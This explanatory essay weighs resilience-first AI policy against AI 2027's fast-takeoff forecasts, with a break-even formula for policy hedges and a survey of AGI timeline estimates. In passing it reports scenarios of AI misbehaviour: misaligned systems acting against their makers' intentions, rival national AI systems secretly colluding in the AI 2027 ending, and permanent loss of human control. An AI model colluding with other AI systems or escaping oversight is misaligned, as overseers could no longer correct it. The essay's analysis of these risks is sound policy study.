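# Asymmetric Costs of Error as an Argument Against Resilience-First AI Policy

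## What resilience-first AI policy is, and who disputes it

Researchers disagree about how quickly AI will change the world. Some expect it to spread over decades, as electricity and the internet did, and want governments to concentrate on making society better at absorbing harm. Others think AI could go from roughly human ability to far beyond it within a few years or even months, which would leave society little time to absorb the harm.

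Resilience-first AI policy is one way for governments to act before anyone knows which forecast is right. It relies mainly on society's capacity to withstand harm as the defence against AI catastrophe and, with limited exceptions, avoids restricting who may hold powerful AI. Its best-known defenders are Arvind Narayanan, a professor of computer science at Princeton University, and Sayash Kapoor, a doctoral candidate there. They set it out in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. Their most prominent critics belong to the AI Futures Project, a small group that forecasts AI progress and published the widely read scenario *AI 2027* in the same month.

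### The normal technology thesis

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI is a normal technology, meaning that its effects will arrive gradually through deployment, as with earlier general-purpose technologies, and that people can stay in control without drastic measures. They offer this view as a description of present AI, a prediction, and advice on how to treat the technology. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so people misread the word "normal" when they take it to mean that AI will matter little.

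The prediction depends on distinguishing four stages. Invention produces new AI methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns the methods into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product, and diffusion is the wider social process through which use grows, often after firms have reorganised and legislatures have changed the law. Each stage has its own speed limit, so a sudden advance in methods doesn't raise the limits on later stages.

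Narayanan and Kapoor use electrification as their model of slow adoption. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station, electricity had little visible effect on productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little from electric power until they redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and organised workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect safety concerns to slow adoption further where mistakes can do serious harm. Their example is a sepsis prediction tool from the health software company Epic, which looked accurate in internal validation but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its test results partly reflected cases that doctors were already treating.

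Narayanan and Kapoor base their policy conclusion on where they think AI's risks arise. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they restate their thesis as a causal claim: a long chain runs from a new capability to its impact on society, and both benefits and risks arise when someone deploys AI, not when someone develops it. Companies, professions and regulators can act at every link in that chain. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore worry less than their critics about the speed of progress inside the laboratories. They hold this view even for AI systems that improve themselves, because many of the limits on a system's power lie outside it, and the system cannot remove those by redesigning itself.

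They also doubt that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, is a coherent idea as people usually conceive it. They think AI should be compared with people who use AI, and they expect those people to keep up in most work that matters. They therefore see control as ordinary engineering, in which operators audit and monitor systems, restrict what they can reach, and build in circuit breakers that halt them when something goes wrong. They do not want to rely on alignment, the effort to train AI systems to behave as people intend.

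The argument about misuse does not depend on slow diffusion. The journalist Derek Thompson, in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), took up the thesis and asked whether AI really is normal. Kapoor and Narayanan answered in a May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. By their account, Thompson accepts that the economic effects will be slow but thinks the risks of cyberattack and biological attack could justify extraordinary government action. They concede that an attacker does not have to wait for organisations to adopt anything. Their argument about misuse depends instead on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a given capability, and on how far society can shift that balance by preparing. Someone can therefore accept their account of slow adoption in factories and hospitals and still reject their safety policy.

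### Resilience and nonproliferation

Resilience is a society's capacity, built up before harm occurs, to limit damage from shocks and recover from them. Narayanan and Kapoor borrow the idea from Marchant and Stevens, who described four ways of governing a new technology. Risk analysis and precaution are used before harm occurs, and liability and resilience after it. Narayanan and Kapoor place resilience partly in both groups, because the preparation happens before the harm but helps afterward.

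The shocks they have in mind include a sudden rise in what attackers can do, the theft of a leading company's model, and the release of a powerful open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. A resilient society stops many such shocks from causing harm and limits the damage from the rest. For computer security, this means paying people who find and report vulnerabilities, patching faster, and giving schools, hospitals and power grids the AI-assisted testing that technology companies already use. For biological attacks, it means screening orders for synthetic biology and tracking dangerous materials. These defences work whether or not the attacker used AI.

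They reject nonproliferation, which covers policies that limit how many actors can obtain powerful AI, such as licences to build or distribute it, export controls on the hardware, or bans on open-weight models. They consider such limits hard to enforce and think that relying on them leaves society brittle. They also use the word for a general tendency to put control at the most central level available, with governments or model developers. The resilience approach usually puts control as close to the user as possible. A developer who strips dual-use knowledge out of a model, or stops customers from modifying it, practises nonproliferation in this wider sense.

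### The four groups of resilience measures

Narayanan and Kapoor sort the proposals for resilience into four groups:

1. Broad societal resilience, which means protecting the foundations of democracy, especially those that AI weakens, such as the free press and equitable labour markets.
2. The groundwork for technical defences and good policymaking. This includes research on AI risks, transparency requirements for developers of high-stakes systems, technical expertise in government, international cooperation and public literacy about AI.
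3. Protections that help whatever AI turns out to be, such as early warning systems, defences against known risks, incentives for defenders to adopt AI, duties to report adverse events, and legal protection for researchers and whistleblowers.
4. Measures that spread AI, and authority over it, more widely. Governments would promote competition, including through open model releases, make AI widely available for defence, and divide oversight among several regulators, ideally in competition with each other.

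Narayanan and Kapoor call the first three groups "no regret" policies because they expect these measures to help however AI develops. They do not say this of the measures that spread AI widely. If AI is a normal technology, wide access helps because defenders get the same tools as attackers and no single company's failure disables the whole system. But they write that defence against a superintelligence would require humanity to concentrate power and control the technology centrally. Open releases make this harder, since nobody can control the further spread of a model once its weights are public, and a government that wanted to halt dangerous development everywhere at once would face many more actors. Narayanan and Kapoor write that fostering open-source AI risks "unleashing out-of-control superintelligence" if their picture of the future is wrong.

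They still recommend these measures, cautiously and for now, and tell policymakers to be better prepared to change course if AI's trajectory changes.

### How firmly the authors hold the position

The writers who proposed resilience-first policy describe the future in their essay as the median outcome and say they cannot be certain of it, although critics sometimes treat the policy as a bet that nothing dramatic will happen. They decline to put probabilities on the alternatives because they think nobody has sound grounds for such numbers. Instead they ask for robustness, meaning that policymakers should prefer measures that stay helpful, or at least harmless, if the assumptions behind them turn out to be false. Spreading powerful AI widely fits that principle less well than the rest of the programme does, for the reason they themselves give. They also want governments to treat reducing uncertainty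 as a goal in its own right, by funding research on risks and monitoring how people use AI and how it fails.

They do not oppose every restriction. In the May 2026 essay, they describe three marks of an "extraordinary" intervention: it addresses harms that people anticipate but have not yet seen, it burdens actors who are not directly responsible for the harm, and it bypasses the normal processes of government, for example through an emergency declaration. The more of these marks a measure has, the stronger the justification it needs. Voluntary evaluations of new models before release rank low on this scale and, if done well, could give defenders time to prepare. They call American export controls on chips "a modest intervention" on which reasonable people can differ. They also accept that limiting access to advanced systems might help in the short run, but they object to relying on such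 limits because they estimate that others would catch up within a few months at most.

In their latest statement, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) still emphasise resilience, but as part of a broad portfolio of defences that includes alignment. They write that resilience, the most neglected part, "must become central". They also announced a research organisation called STABL, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab.

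### AI 2027 and the fast takeoff

A fast takeoff is a rise from roughly human-level to far superhuman AI within months or a few years, usually through AI automating AI research. Once AI systems can do the work of AI researchers, they help build better systems, which do the research faster. Writers on the subject call this loop recursive self-improvement and its hypothesized result an intelligence explosion.

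Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, gave the idea its most detailed popular form. They predicted that superhuman AI would have a larger impact over the next decade than the Industrial Revolution had, and wrote a dated story of how that might happen, with one ending in which developers race on and another in which they slow down. They called it a forecast, not a recommendation. In the story, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. They later added a note that 2027 had been their most likely year for artificial general intelligence (AGI), and that their median estimates were somewhat later. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that quantitative measures of progress were moving at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, a figure they raised to about 75 per cent in July 2026. At 65 per cent, the move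 from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, without adjusting for slower growth in computing power and staff.

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* is the AI Futures Project's reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, written by Scott Alexander, who also co-wrote the scenario. It disputes six of their claims: that advanced AI will diffuse slowly, that AI progress faces strict speed limits, that superintelligence is meaningless or impossible, that control without alignment is enough, that policymakers can set "speculative" risks aside, and that nobody needs to prepare for dangers that are not yet close. All six objections rest on the expectation that recursive self-improvement will begin within two to ten years.

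Alexander's point about diffusion is the one most relevant to resilience. He thinks the pace of adoption depends on the boldest users rather than the most cautious, and that the users who matter most are AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies face little regulation and already use their own newest models. An intelligence explosion could therefore happen inside a few firms before it reached the hospitals and factories where Narayanan and Kapoor expect society to slow AI down. Alexander agrees with them that progress will be continuous, but continuous progress can still be very fast.

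In the September 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor answer that a system that improves itself in the laboratory still has to get past bottlenecks in the outside world. Alexander wrote that his group considers the two Princeton authors "maybe 75% allies", since both camps want transparency requirements, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, and Narayanan and Kapoor don't regard his group as an enemy either.

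### What both camps agreed to in November 2025

The two camps then wrote an essay together, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which the magazine Asterisk published. It grew out of a July 2025 workshop where several of them spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near term and were surprised to find none. Nicholas Carlini, who belonged to neither team, brought the group together and wrote the first draft. Half of the essay covers policies that both sides support, and the other half covers forecasts.

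The forecasts depend on the definition of "strong AGI", which here means something like "humans in the cloud", AI systems that learn, adapt, work on their own and coordinate with each other at least as well as the best humans, and that do virtually everything humans can do, faster and more cheaply. AI 2027's authors broadly accept that AI is a normal technology until such systems exist. Until then, when AI automates one task, people move to another, and research speeds up only moderately because something else becomes the bottleneck.

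Narayanan and Kapoor in turn concede that if somebody develops and deploys strong AGI within the next decade, things will not be normal at all, and "the normal technology view has failed and/or is no longer useful". Strong AGI would by definition match the best humans at taking up new tasks, so displaced workers could no longer move into new kinds of work, as they usually do. Narayanan and Kapoor think strong AGI is unlikely to arrive that soon because, in their view, nobody can build it in a laboratory alone. It would need long interaction with the real world, which would limit how fast it could be developed. Their framework might survive if strong AGI arrived more slowly.

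Both camps now agree on what near-term strong AGI would mean for the normal technology thesis. They still disagree about whether it is coming and how much policymakers should do about the chance that it is.

They also agreed it was possible that by 2027 or 2028 AI systems would outscore human experts on every capability benchmark that the leading companies then cited, but they disagreed about what this would prove. Narayanan and Kapoor consider benchmarks poor measures of real work and expect humans to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years, while AI 2027 treats some of the same benchmarks as important evidence of how close AI is to automating AI research. None of them would be much surprised if AI still could not reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website at the end of 2029. All agreed that AI would be at least as big a deal as the internet, and that strong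 AGI would probably not arrive before 2029. The three participants from AI 2027 had median dates for strong AGI of 2030 (Daniel Kokotajlo), 2033 (Thomas Larsen) and 2035 (Eli Lifland).

On 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reported in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that all the group's forecasters now expected AI to surpass human AI researchers in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. They put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at between 35 and 65 per cent. "Probably not before 2029" is therefore no longer common ground. The shared statement about what strong AGI would mean is unaffected, because it did not depend on a date.

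In the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor also explain why they resist a middle position between the two forecasts. They see each as a coherent account of how technology affects society, and think a mixture of the two risks contradicting itself. They add in passing that, if they are wrong, they are therefore more likely to be "wrong wholesale than slightly wrong". The slow spread of AI, the many points of control and the time to adapt all rest on the same account of cause and effect, so all three could fail together, which would be a larger error than AI spreading a few years earlier than predicted.

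A footnote in the guide says the whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if someone achieves recursive self-improvement. In a July lecture to machine learning researchers, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) defended the framework as correct "unless and until" a discontinuity of that kind occurs. He said he takes the possibility seriously but is not very worried about it. Kapoor and colleagues have since made measuring progress towards recursive self-improvement the first item on STABL's research agenda. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading AI agents had produced, and the team concluded that the agents could not yet do open-ended AI research. They repeated that conclusion when they announced STABL on 10 November 2026, the day the AI Futures Project moved its forecast to 2027.

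## The argument that the two possible mistakes cost different amounts

Governments have to choose AI policies while these forecasts are still far apart, so they risk either preparing for a fast takeoff that never comes or counting on gradual change and meeting a fast takeoff unprepared. If the second mistake would do far more harm than the first, a government may have good reason to prepare even while it believes that AI will probably be a normal technology. Homeowners reason this way when they insure against fires they don't expect. Thompson asked of the normal technology essay, "But what if it's wrong?", even though he had called it one of the best and wisest pieces he had seen about AI.

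Written out in full, the argument runs as follows:

1. A fast takeoff has a non-negligible chance of happening.
2. If it found society unprepared, the losses would be very large and perhaps permanent.
3. Preparation has to start before the evidence for a fast takeoff is conclusive.
4. Preparing for a fast takeoff that never comes costs far less than meeting one unprepared, and governments can undo the preparations.
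5. Policymakers should therefore hedge against a fast takeoff, even if they think AI will probably be a normal technology.

To hedge, in this sense, is to take a measure mainly to reduce losses in a future one thinks less likely.

### Where the premises come from

The list is a reconstruction from several writers. In his reply for the AI Futures Project, Scott Alexander argues that AI will soon begin to improve itself, that the result would be dangerous, and that people should prepare early. He does not argue that needless preparation does little harm, or that governments can reverse it.

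His forecast is also stronger than the argument requires, since hedging makes sense as long as the chance of what he predicts is too large to ignore. Narayanan and Kapoor leave room for such a chance when they admit they might be wrong.

Alexander describes the losses most clearly near the end of his reply. He hopes for the world Narayanan and Kapoor describe, where institutions deliberate before they adopt AI and people have many chances to learn from mistakes. But he also wants to be ready for a world where "we get exactly one chance to handle the biggest risk of all". The number of chances matters because resilience depends partly on recovery, and a society that had permanently lost control of its AI systems could not recover.

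He argues that good defences might not be enough. Giving defenders the same tools as attackers works against some dangers, he thinks, but fails if the AI systems on both sides are misaligned, meaning that they act against the intentions of the people who built or use them. In the worst ending of *AI 2027*, the United States and China each rely on such a system for protection against the other, and the two systems make a deal with each other. Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect anything like this, but they agreed in the joint Asterisk essay that rapid gains in AI capability would be dangerous and potentially catastrophic if they happened in secret.

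### Alexander's case for preparing early

Narayanan and Kapoor reject a fast takeoff, so they see no need to plan for a world beyond the one they describe. They compare the present to the start of the Industrial Revolution, when people could usefully have prepared for industry but could not have predicted electricity or computers. Alexander takes the comparison to imply a gap of roughly 50 to 100 years, but stresses that this is his guess and that they have given no dates. He then accepts a long delay for the sake of argument and asks what people should do about a crisis that might be 25, 50, 100 or 200 years away.

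Alexander thinks they should start now, and gives four examples of problems that people wish earlier generations had tackled. A large shift to nuclear power would help with climate change but could now take decades. The American federal debt has reached $36 trillion. Doctors prescribed antibiotics so freely that some bacteria now resist almost all of them, and major cities built too few houses. He concedes that distant risks are harder to foresee and prevent, so early work on them is less valuable, but concludes that "some basic common-sense steps" against sufficiently dire risks can still be worthwhile.

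That conclusion is more modest than the reconstructed argument, and it addresses a different worry. Alexander asks what to do if the crisis is real but far away, while the reconstructed argument concerns a crisis that may never happen but would move too fast for a late response if it did. His examples are also all problems that became serious, so they show that delay is harmful when a danger is real, but not how often people have prepared for dangers that never arrived.

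Alexander addresses that objection in discussing COVID-19. On 3 March 2020 the economist Tyler Cowen contrasted people who extrapolated the new virus's growth and expected a pandemic with people who trusted the general rule that most of the world, most of the time, changes slowly. Alexander thinks people should have acted on their best guess then, without waiting for certainty that might come too late. He thinks it is fair to choose this example over false alarms such as the Halley's Comet scare of 1910, because he only wants people to use expert judgment, risk-benefit analysis and common sense. He objects to treating deep uncertainty about a danger as proof of safety. He is right about that, but it doesn't tell a government how much to spend or on what.

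The practical reason for starting early is that governments need years to recruit scarce experts, set up secure testing and write flexible legal powers, as Winter and Bullock (2026) point out in *Radical Optionality*, an essay from the Institute for Law & AI. Winter and Bullock expect governments that wait until the risks and benefits are unmistakable to miss the best time for a proportionate response.

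### How cheap needless preparation is

Winter and Bullock also argue most directly that needless preparation is cheap. They want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now, while building the institutions, powers and sources of information they would need to regulate well later. They expect this to place negligible burdens on AI companies, so taxpayers would bear nearly all of the cost. They see a real possibility that, within ten years, AI will bring a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution, and conclude that governments should be willing to spend almost unlimited money, effort and political capital on preparation. Even if the money spent on a measure had a 95 per cent chance of being wasted, they write, a 5 per cent chance of some good effect would justify the cost a thousand times over.

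Their arithmetic depends on a very large benefit. With a 5 per cent chance of success, a measure breaks even if success is worth 20 times its cost, but it repays its cost a thousand times over only if success is worth 20,000 times its cost. For a $100 million programme, success would have to be worth $2 trillion. That is conceivable if the programme helped to prevent a global disaster, but someone has to explain how it would help. The 95 per cent chance of failure also covers every way of wasting money, including bad design, so it is not an estimate of the chance that AI will be normal.

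Winter and Bullock do not extend the claim to every precaution. They consider lost innovation a serious harm, and they call an international ban on frontier AI development and a moratorium on building data centres bad policies. They cite nuclear power, one of Alexander's examples, as a warning about overregulation, writing that rules that made it uncompetitive have probably led to hundreds of thousands of early deaths from air pollution. They also warn that regulatory regimes are harder to change than people expect, and that changing them can be costly.

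A government can close a testing programme more easily than it can dismantle a licensing system that companies and officials have organised their work around. In their May 2026 essay *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that nonproliferation in particular would require governments to keep tightening limits on access as AI became cheaper to build, and that emergency powers could become permanent. The premise that governments can prepare cheaply and reverse course later is therefore plausible for some hedges but doubtful for others.

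### The break-even probability

A simple formula shows how the cost of a hedge and its usefulness combine. Suppose a hedge costs C if AI turns out to be normal, and brings a net benefit B if there is a fast takeoff, after subtracting whatever the hedge costs in that world too. Let p be the probability of a fast takeoff. The expected gain from the hedge is then

p × B − (1 − p) × C

and this is above zero when

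p > C / (B + C).

The fraction on the right is the break-even probability, the chance of a fast takeoff above which the hedge is worth its cost.

Medicine has used the same rule for decades. It applies when a doctor must decide whether to treat a patient who might not have the disease and no further test is available. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) credits the rule to Pauker and Kassirer, who compared the net benefit of treatment, B, with its net harm, H. B is how much better off a sick patient is with treatment than without it, and H is how much worse off a healthy patient is. The doctor should treat when the probability of disease is above 1/(1 + B/H), which is the same fraction with H in place of C. In an example from *How do physicians decide to treat* (Djulbegovic, Elqayam and colleagues, 2014), the benefit is nine times the harm, so the threshold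 is 10 per cent and the doctor should treat many patients who are probably healthy.

The table applies the rule to three imaginary hedges, using illustrative numbers. B and C can be in any unit, as long as it is the same for both. The last two columns give the expected gain for a policymaker who puts the chance of a fast takeoff at 20 per cent and for one who puts it at 40 per cent.

| Hedge | C | B | Break-even probability | Expected gain at 20% | Expected gain at 40% |
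|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap and useful | 2 | 40 | about 5% | +6.4 | +14.8 |
| Expensive and very useful | 25 | 60 | about 29% | −8 | +9 |
| Expensive and less useful | 25 | 20 | about 56% | −16 | −7 |

One of these policymakers thinks a fast takeoff is twice as likely as the other does, but they disagree about only one of the three hedges. Both would adopt the cheap hedge and reject the less effective of the two expensive ones. Although the two expensive hedges cost the same, the more effective one is justified at a little over half the probability that the other requires.

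B is the amount the hedge saves, which may be a small part of the total loss from the catastrophe. If an unprepared society would lose 1,000 units in a fast takeoff, and a hedge would save 2 per cent of that after its own costs, B would be 20. Someone who argues only from the size of the catastrophe leaves out how much of the loss the hedge would prevent.

An enormous loss can also distort the calculation in the other direction. If extinction counts as an almost infinite loss, any measure with the slightest chance of preventing it has an enormous B, and its break-even probability falls almost to zero. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an earlier essay in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. The wager is the argument that people should believe in God because even a tiny chance of eternal punishment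 outweighs every earthly sacrifice. They add that finite losses can have a similar effect. With billions of lives at stake, even a 1 per cent risk would seem to justify stopping AI development, although they think no sound method supports that figure. How well anyone can estimate p is a separate dispute, but their warning also applies to B, because an advocate who multiplies a guess about effectiveness by a nearly unlimited loss can justify almost any measure.

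A limit on automated AI research might change whether a fast takeoff happens, whereas giving a patient antibiotics does not change whether the patient was already infected. The formula still works if p is the chance of a fast takeoff without the hedge and B includes the value of preventing or delaying a takeoff. If the hedge could cause a takeoff that would not otherwise have happened, that loss belongs in C.

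### When a hedge might make things worse

Narayanan and Kapoor have a more fundamental objection than the cost of hedging. In their original Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they write that the consequences of AI policies are uncertain "not just in magnitude but also in direction". In the formula's terms, they deny that anyone can assume B is positive. A hedge with a negative B has a cost if AI is normal and makes a fast takeoff worse, so it can't be justified however likely a fast takeoff is.

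The formula breaks down when B is negative. *Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making*, another study of the medical threshold, states the rule only for treatments whose net benefit is not negative and whose net harm is above zero. If C is 25 and B is −40, the fraction is about −167 per cent. The hedge is never worthwhile in this case, but a careless reader might misread the negative threshold as favouring it at any probability.

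Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nonproliferation could be a hedge of this kind. If many applications depend on a few permitted models, an attacker who finds one flaw can exploit all of them, as computer worms did with Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. If someone leaks a restricted model, the damage may be greater because society relied on the restriction and neglected its other defences. Limits on who can build advanced models also limit who can study them closely enough to do good safety research. Some centralised safety measures would give AI systems more power. For example, a developer might let a chatbot read users' search histories to judge whether a request was malicious. Narayanan and Kapoor went further in their earlier essay, where they said that restrictions on AI development were likely to increase existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster.

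Winter and Bullock share some of these doubts, even though they favour almost unlimited spending on preparation. They are not sure that restrictions in liberal democracies would reduce the long-run risk of catastrophe, because authoritarian states would almost certainly continue the research. They also point out that powerful AI in the right hands might prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic.

Alexander replies that Narayanan and Kapoor are criticizing the wrong proposals. He does not want to ban open-source AI while leaving large companies alone, and he expects corporate AI to become dangerous long before open-source AI does. Most real proposals, he says, would regulate companies or bind countries by treaty. For example, the United States and China might agree to slow down together, or to keep advanced chips from rogue states. He thinks such measures would reduce the danger from misaligned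 AI and keep companies from gaining too much power. He also doubts that spreading AI widely would help governments respond to surprises. He suggests that a government trying to tighten sanctions on terrorists quickly would rather deal with a few large banks than with thousands of cryptocurrencies.

Each side has a reasonable case about the measures it has in mind, but the two sides often have different measures in mind. Narayanan and Kapoor show that a cautious restriction isn't necessarily safe, but not that every restriction would backfire. A commenter on their earlier essay made this point by asking how they could be confident that restrictions would raise the risk if the future is so hard to forecast. The commenter also asked why policies should have to be helpful if the risk is negligible, but not if it is high. Narayanan and Kapoor's later principle of robustness is more even-handed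 because it covers both cases.

The calculation can also include doubt about whether a hedge would help or harm. Suppose a hedge brings a net loss of 25 units in a normal world. In a fast takeoff, it has a three-in-four chance of bringing a benefit of 60 units and a one-in-four chance of doing 60 units of harm. Its expected B is 45 minus 15, or 30, and the break-even probability rises from about 29 per cent to about 45 per cent. If the hedge is equally likely to help or harm, B is zero and the hedge has no expected net benefit, however likely a fast takeoff is. Narayanan and Kapoor would distrust these odds as much as they distrust forecasts of catastrophe, and someone who agrees with them needs a decision rule that does not rely on probabilities.

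### Judging hedges one at a time

The asymmetry therefore supports particular hedges rather than caution in general, and only when someone can give reasons to think that B is positive and large enough compared with C.

The easiest measures to justify are those that are useful whatever happens. In the joint essay, both camps wanted developers of the most advanced AI to disclose their safety measures, and independent auditors to evaluate models both during and after training. They also wanted governments to hire technical experts and watch for a secret intelligence explosion. A government with such experts would probably regulate ordinary AI better too. If a measure's benefits in a normal world at least equal its costs, C is zero or less, and any positive B is enough to justify it without first settling how fast takeoff would be.

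A requirement that companies get a licence before releasing a powerful model is much harder to judge. Its supporters need to explain how it would reduce losses in a fast takeoff, why it would not weaken other defences, and what harm it would do if AI turned out to be a normal technology. They cannot establish any of this just by pointing to how large the catastrophe might be.

The same test applies to resilience-first policy, including its support for open model releases, but here the gain comes in a normal world and the loss in a fast takeoff. If an open release gained 25 units in a normal world and lost 60 in a fast takeoff, it would be worth making only if the chance of a fast takeoff was below about 29 per cent. A government that promotes open releases accepts this gamble even if nobody estimates the chance.

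Better software patching and screening of synthetic biology orders involve no such gamble, and they would be worth having in either world. But they may do little against the danger that worries Alexander most. A patching programme might cover its costs in a normal world and prevent 10 units of a possible 1,000-unit loss in a fast takeoff. It would clearly be worth having in either case, but in a fast takeoff society would still lose the other 990 units.

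## Judging how likely a fast takeoff is

A policymaker needs an estimate of p, the chance of a fast takeoff, to use the break-even formula, but Narayanan and Kapoor decline to give one.

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor recognise two sound ways to estimate a probability. An insurer can count how often similar drivers have crashed, and a poker player can calculate the odds from an exact model of the game. Neither method works for AI catastrophe, because there is no useful class of similar past events and no precise model of how it would happen. Forecasters therefore rely on personal judgement, and their answers often differ by orders of magnitude. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom because of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject. On that view, a forecaster's judgement is a much weaker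 basis for a licensing law, which restricts freedom, than for a research grant.

### Asteroids, nuclear war and COVID-19

Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative when nobody yet knows whether the true risk is zero and further research could settle the matter. Early in 2025, for example, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and more measurements then settled whether it was on course. Narayanan and Kapoor think a 10 per cent chance of nuclear war in the next decade is different, because it mostly reflects how unpredictable events are, and more observation probably won't resolve that uncertainty. They consider catastrophic misalignment speculative, like the asteroid, and call it by far the most speculative risk they discuss.

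Alexander, in his reply for the AI Futures Project, calls this distinction incoherent. Someone with perfect foreknowledge would give nuclear war a probability of 0 or 100 per cent too, and everyone else has to argue from base rates and incomplete facts. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 runs from 16 to 40 per cent. Two groups of skilled forecasters once differed tenfold over the yearly risk of dying in a nuclear war. The historical base rate of one nuclear conflict in 80 years doesn't settle the matter, because it would be the same even if Vladimir Putin announced a launch on live television.

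Alexander is right that nuclear war has no well-founded number, but the asteroid YR4 is a bigger problem for the distinction, and he doesn't use it. YR4 was speculative by Narayanan and Kapoor's own definition, yet its probability of impact was far better founded than any forecast of nuclear war, because astronomers can model orbits precisely. A speculative risk can therefore have a sound probability, so the label alone is no reason to set AI risk aside. The complaint that AI forecasts lack reference classes and models still holds, even though governments already plan for nuclear war using poor estimates.

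Alexander also thinks the distinction would be dangerous even if it were coherent, and he uses COVID-19 as an example. The sceptics Cowen described in March 2020 had a respectable argument. They found the world hard to model, and Philip Tetlock's research on forecasting had shown that base rates are often more reliable than experts. Others wrote that there was "no evidence" of a coming pandemic because the prediction still required assumptions. They were right about the assumptions, but the prediction came true.

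The episode shows that an unproven forecast can be the best guide available, but not that forecasts of a fast takeoff are that good. By March 2020, people who were worried had case counts from Wuhan and the history of earlier pandemics. Alexander answers that many people at the time refused to treat that history as relevant. This is a fair criticism of them, but it adds no evidence about AI. For his analogy to hold, he would need evidence from AI research comparable to the case counts.

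### What a refusal to give a number implies

Someone who declines to state a probability for a fast takeoff still has to choose a policy. For example, rejecting the cheap hedge in the earlier table makes sense only for someone who thinks a fast takeoff is less than about 5 per cent likely, or who uses a decision rule that doesn't need probabilities.

However, the refusal implies only an upper limit on p, and only if the person accepts the figures for cost and benefit. Narayanan and Kapoor often don't, since they expect many restrictions to backfire, so nobody can infer their p from their opposition to licensing. Elsewhere, they describe gradual change as the median outcome and call strong AGI within a decade unlikely, which puts its probability below 50 per cent. But it could be 2 per cent or 40 per cent, and these would justify very different policies.

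It is also easier to gather evidence about the probability of a fast takeoff, which a hedge depends on, than about the probability of catastrophe, which is the target of their objection. A catastrophe would come at the end of a long chain of events, and a fast takeoff would come much earlier in that chain. People can already measure, though poorly, how much AI research AI systems are doing.

### When AI might automate AI research

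Most published forecasts are about when AI will be able to do AI research, not about how sharply progress would then speed up.

In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a podcast interview from 27 and 28 July 2026, Kokotajlo gave the end of 2028 as his median date for the full automation of AI research and development. By 10 November, he and his colleagues all expected AI to surpass human AI researchers in 2027. Their forecasts had changed before. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), which came three months after the previous estimate, moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is AI so useful for programming that a leading company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it.

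The AI Futures Project based its next update, in mid-2026, on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. Kokotajlo put it at 2. He assumed that uplift minus one doubles every five months and that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus one must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19), or about 4.2, doublings. That is about 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in spring 2028.

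If uplift in mid-2026 were only 1.2, the same calculation would give about 33 months. If uplift were 2 but took ten months to double, it would give about 42 months. The result therefore depends heavily on the doubling time, and Kokotajlo's estimate draws on surveys of Anthropic's employees, who the group thinks probably overestimate how much AI helps them. The forecasts also assume that companies go as fast as is technically feasible. Brendan Halstead, one of the forecasters, lowered the model's 70 per cent chance of an automated coder by January 2030 to 60 per cent because he thought the model was too confident.

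Other forecasters who expect rapid progress are less sure about the dates. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, from earlier in 2026, Ryan Greenblatt put the chance of full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 at a bit below 30 per cent, up from his previous estimate of about 15 per cent. He warned that his guesses were unstable. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, cites a simple forecast by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in which AI automates more than 99 per cent of AI research tasks by 2032.

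Two well-known forecasts estimate when AI will reach a certain level of ability, not how fast a takeoff would be. On 25 November 2026, Google DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg gave "Minimal AGI", his term for AI that can do the cognitive tasks a typical person can, a provisional 65 per cent chance of arriving before 2028, as Digg reported in *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot*. The Forecasting Research Institute, in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), asked when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median answer was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting world events.

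Much of the gap of more than twenty years comes from differences between the questions. AI could meet Legg's standard and still fail the panel's because of a single occupation. It could also automate AI research long before it outperformed the best lawyers and managers. The panel's dates assume that the milestone arrives this century. They are weak evidence against automated AI research by 2030, though they show that many careful forecasters expect the last human advantages to persist for decades.

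People who expected faster AI progress have recently made more accurate forecasts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against the previous 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most. AI experts had also underestimated it, while company leaders had been only slightly too optimistic.

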